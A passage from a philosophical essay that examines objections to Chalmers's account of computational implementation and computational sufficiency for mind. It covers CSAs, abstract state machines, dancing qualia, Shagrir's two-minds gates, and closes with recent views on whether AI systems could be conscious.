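Chalmers chose CSAs partly because he thought he could redescribe any other formalism as a special case of them. Brown objects that CSAs are too powerful to be a model of computation in the usual sense, because their rules can be any functions from the old list of substates to the new values, however complicated. A CSA can therefore do any computation in a single step, using one enormous rule instead of an algorithm.

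A CSA with an infinite list of substates can "compute" uncomputable functions unless its rules are restricted. Suppose the list contains a description of a computer program, and a rule sets one substate to 1 if that program would eventually stop and to 0 if it would run forever. This function is well defined, but Turing proved that no algorithm computes it. An obvious repair is to require a finite description of all the rules together, as there is for a Turing machine. The problem does not affect finite CSAs, and Chalmers's argument about the brain uses only those.

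Sprevak makes the opposite complaint, that translation into a CSA loses information. A Turing machine has a head, which controls what happens, and a tape, which holds the data. Engineers care about this division, since a machine can have a simple head and an elaborate tape or the reverse. In the CSA, the head and the squares of the tape are all items on one list. A Turing machine's head must also pass over every square between 1 and 15,000 to get from one to the other. The CSA can reproduce this behaviour only through its particular rules, because the formalism allows a substate to depend directly on a distant one.

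Sprevak argues that if labels were added to the CSA to mark some items as data and others as control, each formalism would need its own labels. ACT-R, a general model of human cognition, separates facts from procedures and divides the mind into modules. MOSAIC, a model of how the brain controls movement, runs continuously and has no common clock. A set of labels that suited every formalism would be a list of the formalisms, not a general theory.

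Sprevak is right that a CSA is a poor way to express these models. This only slightly weakens the case for computational sufficiency, because he accepts that a system that fits MOSAIC almost certainly also implements some CSA. The argument about minds needs a CSA that captures what affects what in the brain, whether or not psychologists would find it illuminating.

### Abstract state machines

Miłkowski (2011), in *Beyond Formal Structure*, suggests replacing the CSA with the abstract state machine (ASM), a formalism developed by the computer scientist Yuri Gurevich. It can describe algorithms at any chosen level of detail and provides a way to determine when a detailed description implements a coarser one. Its basic assumptions are that an algorithm determines a sequence of states for each valid input, that each state is a mathematical structure, and that a fixed, finite description determines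 the transitions. A further assumption allows only plainly computable operations in the initial state, which keeps the machine within the limits of ordinary computation.

At a coarse level, the divisor machine takes the pair (115, 20) to (20, 15) in a single step. A finer ASM finds the remainder by repeated subtraction, going from 115 through 95, 75, 55 and 35 to 15. A still finer one works on individual binary digits. Roughly, a finer machine implements a coarser one when each coarse step corresponds to a sequence of fine steps.

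Chalmers welcomes the suggestion, and it helps his account in three ways. ASMs must have a finite description, which answers Brown's objection about uncomputable functions. Their states can be any structure, so a state can contain a head and a tape as different kinds of thing, which removes much of Sprevak's complaint. There is also a worked-out theory of how a detailed ASM computation relates to a more abstract one, and Chalmers needs such a theory for his two-stage treatment of pointers.

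Miłkowski thinks that even ASMs are not enough. He imagines a Turing machine made of steel and rubber that only replaces "T" with "F" and "F" with "T" on a paper tape. Its head is so worn that it tears the paper while reading, and no symbol appears. No CSA for the machine predicts this, because a CSA's list of substates includes nothing about wear. An ASM for the algorithm wouldn't predict it either. Breakdowns matter in cognitive science because the effects of brain damage are some of the best evidence about which computations a brain performs.

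Timing is another problem. In mental rotation experiments, people take longer to judge whether two shapes match when the angle between them is larger. Psychologists treat these delays as evidence about what the mind is doing, but a step in an abstract model has no duration in seconds. Miłkowski also objects to Chalmers's method of approximating analogue computers digitally, as closely as one likes. The digital copy works through different causes, so on this account the computation would belong to the simulation and not to the analogue machine.

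He proposes combining the abstract specification with a blueprint of the mechanism at three levels: what the parts consist of, how they interact, and what the whole does in its surroundings. Only the level of interacting parts needs to mirror the formal structure. The blueprint would show how fast the machine runs and how it can fail.

These are good reasons to want more than a formal description when explaining a brain, but weaker reasons to change the definition of implementation. A full account of a laptop includes its weight, but we don't need the weight to decide whether the laptop is running a word processor. The worn-out machine does not implement the negation program, and Chalmers's definition gives that result, because "T" no longer reliably leads to "F".

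### What computation explains

Egan objects that Chalmers's 1993 thesis of computational explanation is too loose to be interesting. Chalmers had written that his framework could accommodate even the psychologist James Gibson's theory, because perception as Gibson imagined it would still depend on causal mechanisms. Egan says that by this standard, doorbells and mousetraps are computational devices too.

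Chalmers now concedes that the thesis was too strong as a claim about explanation. He defends the narrower claim that computational explanation is the most abstract kind that still gives a full recipe for building the mechanism. A more abstract explanation would leave the builder with choices about how the mechanism works, while a more detailed one would specify materials that the builder could change.

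Marr's theory of edge detection fits this well. The formula specifies what to compute, but a builder could blur the image and then apply ∇², combine the two operations into a single filter, or use Fourier transforms, which break the image down into waves. So Egan's explanation does not fully specify the steps, which makes it more abstract than a computational explanation in Chalmers's sense. It still explains why the visual system succeeds. The sign changes tend to fall at the boundaries of objects, and a description of the steps alone would not include that fact.

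The word "full" is a problem because whether a recipe is full depends on which parts the builder has. "Find the remainder" is enough for a builder who has a part that finds remainders, but not for one who has only relays. If a single part could compute ∇²(G ∗ I), Marr's formula would be a one-line recipe, much like Brown's CSA that does everything in one step. Chalmers's thesis therefore picks out a definite level only after someone specifies which operations count as basic. ASMs make that choice explicit but don't settle it. For the brain, Chalmers can point to the level that determines behaviour, though cognitive scientists seldom work with recipes that detailed.

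The same recipe would build both of Rescorla's machines, the base-10 one and the base-13 one, so it cannot explain why one finds greatest common divisors and the other does not. The explanation has to mention what the numerals represent. Rescorla thinks such explanations are central to cognitive science, and he argued in his commentary that Chalmers's purely causal notion of computation has no basis in the field. Chalmers's narrower thesis still holds, because "add 1" does not tell a builder which notation to use and so is not a full recipe. But narrowing the thesis leaves out the explanation of why a system gets things right, which psychologists often want to know.

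A builder who followed a recipe for only the lift's causal topology might produce the box with the red light instead of a lift. Similarly, something with the same causal topology as a mousetrap need not catch mice. A recipe for causal topology is complete only for properties that the topology guarantees. Chalmers claims that these include the most important properties of minds, but not those of lifts and mousetraps.

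## Is running the right computation enough for a mind?

A computer simulation of a furnace can predict the temperature of every room in a house, but it can't heat the house. Harnad (2012) argues in *The Causal Topography of Cognition* that a simulated mind would likewise not feel anything. No planets move in a simulation of the solar system. An artificial heart can pump blood because it has the physical properties that pumping requires, whereas a simulated heart is only a program that describes them.

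Harnad thinks computers can model almost any physical process well enough to explain how it works, just as the equation x² + y² = r² describes a circle without being round. But he sees no reason to think that simulating a mind produces one, any more than simulating a furnace produces heat. He suggests that people treat minds as an exception because feeling is invisible to everyone except the one who feels. Anyone can see that nothing is moving in a simulated solar system, but nobody can look into a simulated brain and see that feeling is missing.

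Chalmers had already answered this objection in the 1993 paper. A program is abstract, but a computer running it is a physical system whose circuits affect one another much as neurons do. If the program specifies the causal topology of the thing it models, the running computer has that topology too, along with every property that depends only on it. Chalmers claims that having a mind is such a property, whereas heat is not, and neither is being a hurricane, which requires air. He also uses the distinction between a program and the machine running it against Searle's argument that programs have only syntax while minds have meaning, since the machine has more than syntax even if its program does not.

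Harnad agrees that a computer simulating planets has real causal structure, but he thinks it is the wrong structure, because hardware executing an algorithm differs causally from planets attracting one another. Chalmers accepts this about planets. The two disagree about whether feeling is like gravity or like the four-step cycle of the two relays, which water valves could reproduce exactly. Chalmers notes that the idea of a hurricane includes air, while the idea of a mind doesn't obviously include any particular material. This is weak evidence that a mind needs no particular material, since the everyday idea of lightning doesn't include electric charge, yet lightning turned out to require it. Chalmers needs a positive reason to think that experience depends only on causal topology.

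### Dancing qualia

Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks. Chalmers assumes for the sake of argument that two systems with the same causal topology could have different qualia, and tries to show that this leads to an absurd result.

1. Suppose that a brain and a silicon system have the same causal topology but different experiences.
2. In principle, a surgeon could turn the brain into the silicon system by replacing its neurons one at a time with chips that respond to the same inputs with the same outputs.
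3. Somewhere in this series there must be two systems that differ in less than a tenth of their parts and yet have different experiences. If we divide the series into eleven equal stages, at least one stage must change the experience, or the brain and the silicon system would have the same experiences after all.
4. Take the system in this pair that has more neurons. Next to the neural circuit that makes the difference, install the equivalent silicon circuit, with a switch that puts one or the other in control.
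5. Flipping the switch changes the experience. A tomato that looked bright red might now look bright blue.
6. Both circuits send the same signals to the rest of the brain. The person therefore says and does the same things as before, and forms the same memories. Someone could flip the switch back and forth, making red and blue "dance" before the person's mind, and the person would never notice.

Chalmers finds this result so implausible that he rejects the assumption in step 1. To resist the argument, a critic must deny that people can notice changes in their experience in a way that affects what they go on to think or do.

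Harnad disagrees. He says no effect reveals the change because Chalmers stipulated that the two circuits have the same effects. The change in feeling could still be very large. Harnad also denies that noticing must consist in a change of function, because noticing itself feels like something. A system that had lost all feeling would still say that it had feelings, and it would be wrong. Harnad doesn't claim that such systems could exist, only that Chalmers's argument doesn't rule them out. He calls his alternative "dynamism", the view that feeling may depend on some physical property, not necessarily a biological one, that causal topology leaves out.

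Chalmers argues that a critic must accept that a tomato could change from looking red to looking blue to someone awake and attentive, who would go on believing it had looked red all along. People do miss large changes when their attention is elsewhere, but this person would miss the change however closely they looked. Harnad is right that the person's failure to report a change is no evidence that the experience stayed the same, because the thought experiment guarantees that failure, but Chalmers does not use it as evidence of that. Harnad's case, in which feeling vanishes altogether, is easier to accept because it doesn't involve someone who still has experiences but fails to notice that they have changed.

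Chalmers's dancing qualia argument makes the premise plausible but doesn't prove it, because it would be strange but not impossible for a person's experience to switch back and forth without the person noticing. Chalmers accepts that a system organized like a person but without experience is metaphysically possible, so he has to treat the link between experience and noticing as a law of nature rather than a matter of logic. He supports this law by arguing that nature would be very odd without it.

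The argument may also prove more than Chalmers wants. If the replacement circuit were a lookup table that matched the old circuit's responses, the rest of the brain would receive the same signals, and the person would still be unable to report a change. If that is enough to show that the experience stays the same, then about a dozen large lookup tables wired together might have a brain's experiences while sharing little of its causal topology. This would undermine Chalmers's claim that the fine detail inside the circuits matters, though it would not refute computational sufficiency, since it would add to the systems that have minds. He could block this conclusion by saying that some of the noticing happens inside the replaced circuit, but his argument would then depend on where in the brain noticing occurs.

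### From silicon neurons to software

An ordinary computer differs from chips wired together like neurons because one processor may update thousands of simulated neurons in turn. To connect the two cases, Chalmers imagines replacing each neuron with a demon that does the same work. One demon then takes over the work of two neighbouring demons, and so on, until a single demon keeps track of the whole brain using marks on paper or its own memory. He sees no stage at which the experience would plausibly change or disappear.

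The result is a version of Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding, because the man doesn't understand the Chinese. Chalmers replies that the mind belongs to the whole system. The demon only ensures that the marks affect one another as the neurons did, so Chalmers argues that it would no more share the system's experiences than those of an ant that crawled into its skull.

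The merging has to preserve causal topology, as the two-part machine shows. A clerk with two slips of paper can do the work of both relays by reading the slips and writing the new values. If the slips read 0 and 1, the clerk writes 1 and 1. If somebody first changes the 0 to a 1, the clerk writes 1 and 0. Each slip can vary separately and makes its own difference to what follows, so the causal topology survives. If the clerk instead threw away the slips and worked from a list of correct answers, he would preserve only the machine's behaviour.

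A critic like Harnad can object that the slips never act on each other directly, because the clerk mediates every interaction. Under Chalmers's definition, how a causal link works doesn't matter, so a clerk can serve as one just as well as a wire can. Anyone who thinks the physical nature of the links matters will reject the argument here, even if they accept that a mind could be made of silicon neurons.

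Harnad also questions how much of a person a computer could run. Sensing and moving are physical processes, like heating, and no program can do them without sensors and moving parts. He suspects that such processes occur throughout most of the brain, leaving no purely computational core, but he treats this as an empirical question. Even if he is right, that would not be enough to refute Chalmers, who needs only that each part of the brain has finitely many states that affect the other parts.

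### Two minds in one machine

Shagrir argues that one brain might implement two minds, though he accepts Chalmers's answer to Putnam and so does not think that rocks implement minds. In *Computation, implementation, cognition*, he begins with a two-input electronic gate. The gate outputs over 5 volts if both inputs exceed 5 volts, under 2.5 volts if both are under 2.5, and between 2.5 and 5 volts otherwise. Which function the gate computes depends on which voltages count as 1.

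| Inputs (volts) | Output (volts) | If "1" means over 5 | If "1" means over 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | under 2.5 | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 2.5 to 5 | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 1 and 6 | 2.5 to 5 | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 3 and 3 | 2.5 to 5 | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| 3 and 6 | 2.5 to 5 | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| 6 and 6 | over 5 | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

With the cut-off at 5 volts, this is an AND gate, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. With the cut-off at 2.5 volts, it is an OR gate, which gives 1 when at least one input is 1. Both readings use ordinary voltage ranges, unlike Putnam's groupings, and both hold for every possible input, so the gate satisfies Chalmers's definition for both AND and OR.

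Shagrir also describes a gate that computes AND with either cut-off. A chain of four gates that altern ​ates the two kinds computes AND, AND, AND, AND with one cut-off and AND, OR, AND, OR with the other. He infers that an engineer could build a machine of any size that runs two equally complex computations at once. If each computation were enough for a mind, the machine would have two minds. They could be two copies of the same mind in different states, one seeing a red ball and the other a blue one.

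Three ranges of voltage are not enough for this, however, because most computations must at some point turn 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. An input of 3 volts counts as 0 with the 5-volt cut-off and as 1 with the 2.5-volt cut-off, so a gate that reversed it on both readings would have to output more than 5 volts and less than 2.5 volts at once. One of Shagrir's other examples fails for the same reason. He describes a gate meant to compute "exactly one" with the higher cut-off and "not both" with the lower. Given 3 and 6 volts, it outputs more than 5 volts, so with the lower cut-off both inputs and the output count as 1, which breaks the "not both" rule.

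Adding a fourth voltage range repairs the construction. The four ranges between 0 and 10 volts stand for 00, 01, 10 and 11, and one computation uses the first digit while the other uses the second. Three volts stands for 01, and a reversing gate can turn it into 6 volts, which stands for 10. The repaired machine is less mysterious than the original because each wire carries two signals. It resembles a computer running two AI programs at once, which Chalmers gave in 1996 as an example of one piece of matter that might have two minds.

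Shagrir (2012), in *Can a Brain Possess Two Minds?*, uses this result to raise three objections to computational sufficiency. One concerns knowledge. If only the first digits control the machine's limbs, the mind that runs on the second digits would wrongly believe that it was moving the limbs, and it is unclear how anyone could be sure of not being such a mind. Chalmers accepts that one system could have two minds and isn't troubled by this, because it seems no worse than the familiar worry that one might be a brain in a vat, and the mere possibility of such deluded minds gives no reason to think that they are common.

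Shagrir also thinks the result undermines the assumption that the mental supervenes on the physical, meaning that there can be no mental difference without a physical difference. In his example, one physical system has two different experiences at once. But the system's physical state still determines which two minds it has. Supervenience would fail only if two physically identical systems could have different sets of minds, and nothing in the example suggests that they could.

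Shagrir's remaining objection is that computational sufficiency is a poor foundation for a science of the mind. If a brain runs two computations that each suffice for a mind, psychologists can't tell from the thesis alone which one explains the person's behaviour. They could choose the one that moves the limbs, but they would then be relying on a fact about the body as well as the thesis. This is a fair point about explanation, though it doesn't show that either mind is absent. Shagrir later based his main argument for the semantic conception of computation on simultaneous implementation.

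Chalmers offers a restriction for those who find the extra minds hard to accept. A computation would not give a system an additional mind if the system implemented it only by implementing another mind-supporting computation. For example, a coarser description of the same neurons would not add a second mind to a brain.

Chalmers does better to accept the extra minds than to adopt the restriction. The restriction doesn't clearly rule out the second mind in the four-range machine, where neither computation runs by way of the other. It could also undermine his answer to Searle. If the demon memorises the marks and does the whole simulation in its head, the simulated mind runs by way of the demon's own, so the restriction seems to rule out a mind that Chalmers counted as separate in 1993. And running the right computation would no longer be enough by itself, because it would also matter what else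 the system was running.

### What follows for AI

The argument supports the possibility of a machine mind by appealing to a system that copies a brain's fine-grained causal topology. Humanlike behaviour alone isn't enough for the argument to apply to a system, and Chalmers called the Turing test "a weak foundation". The argument therefore leaves open whether language models have minds.

Copying a brain is closer to what Chalmers had in mind. Will, Mitch and colleagues report in *Functional emotions and the Pope's encyclical on AI* that the company Eon Systems has announced an emulation of a fruit fly's brain in a simulated body. Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston objects that the simulated body, not the copied wiring, drives the behaviour. If so, the simulated fly's behaviour is no evidence that the emulation has the same causal topology as a real fly's brain.

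Chalmers (2023), in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, thought it somewhat unlikely that the language models of the time were conscious. In Hayes and Chalmers's interview *Are you a ‘PHILOSOPHICAL ZOMBIE’?* (2026), he says we don't know whether current systems are conscious and that the consensus in the field is "most likely not". He notes that many people discount humanlike behaviour in these systems because the systems learned it by imitation. He is tentatively inclined to think that future systems will be conscious.

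Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, rejects the idea that experience depends on abstract causal topology. He argues that physical processes are continuous and count as computation only when an experiencing agent divides them into a finite set of meaningful states. He concludes that computation cannot produce experience. Chalmers can reply that a computer's relays would affect each other in the same pattern even if nobody had ever labelled their states. But he still needs an objective account of which groupings of physical states count, and Lerchner's argument draws its force from the lack of one.

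Seth (2026), in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, thinks consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. Defenders of this view must say what would happen to experience as chips replaced neurons. They can deny that a chip could do everything a living neuron does, in which case the dancing qualia argument does not apply. Otherwise they must accept that a person's experience could change without the person being able to notice.

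In *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues grant that experience depends on a system's organisation and ask how much of that organisation matters. They describe a system at five levels, from behaviour, through computation and intrinsic causal structure, to the whole organism and its interaction with its environment. If experience depends on the whole organism, even a perfect copy of the brain's causal topology might leave out something essential.
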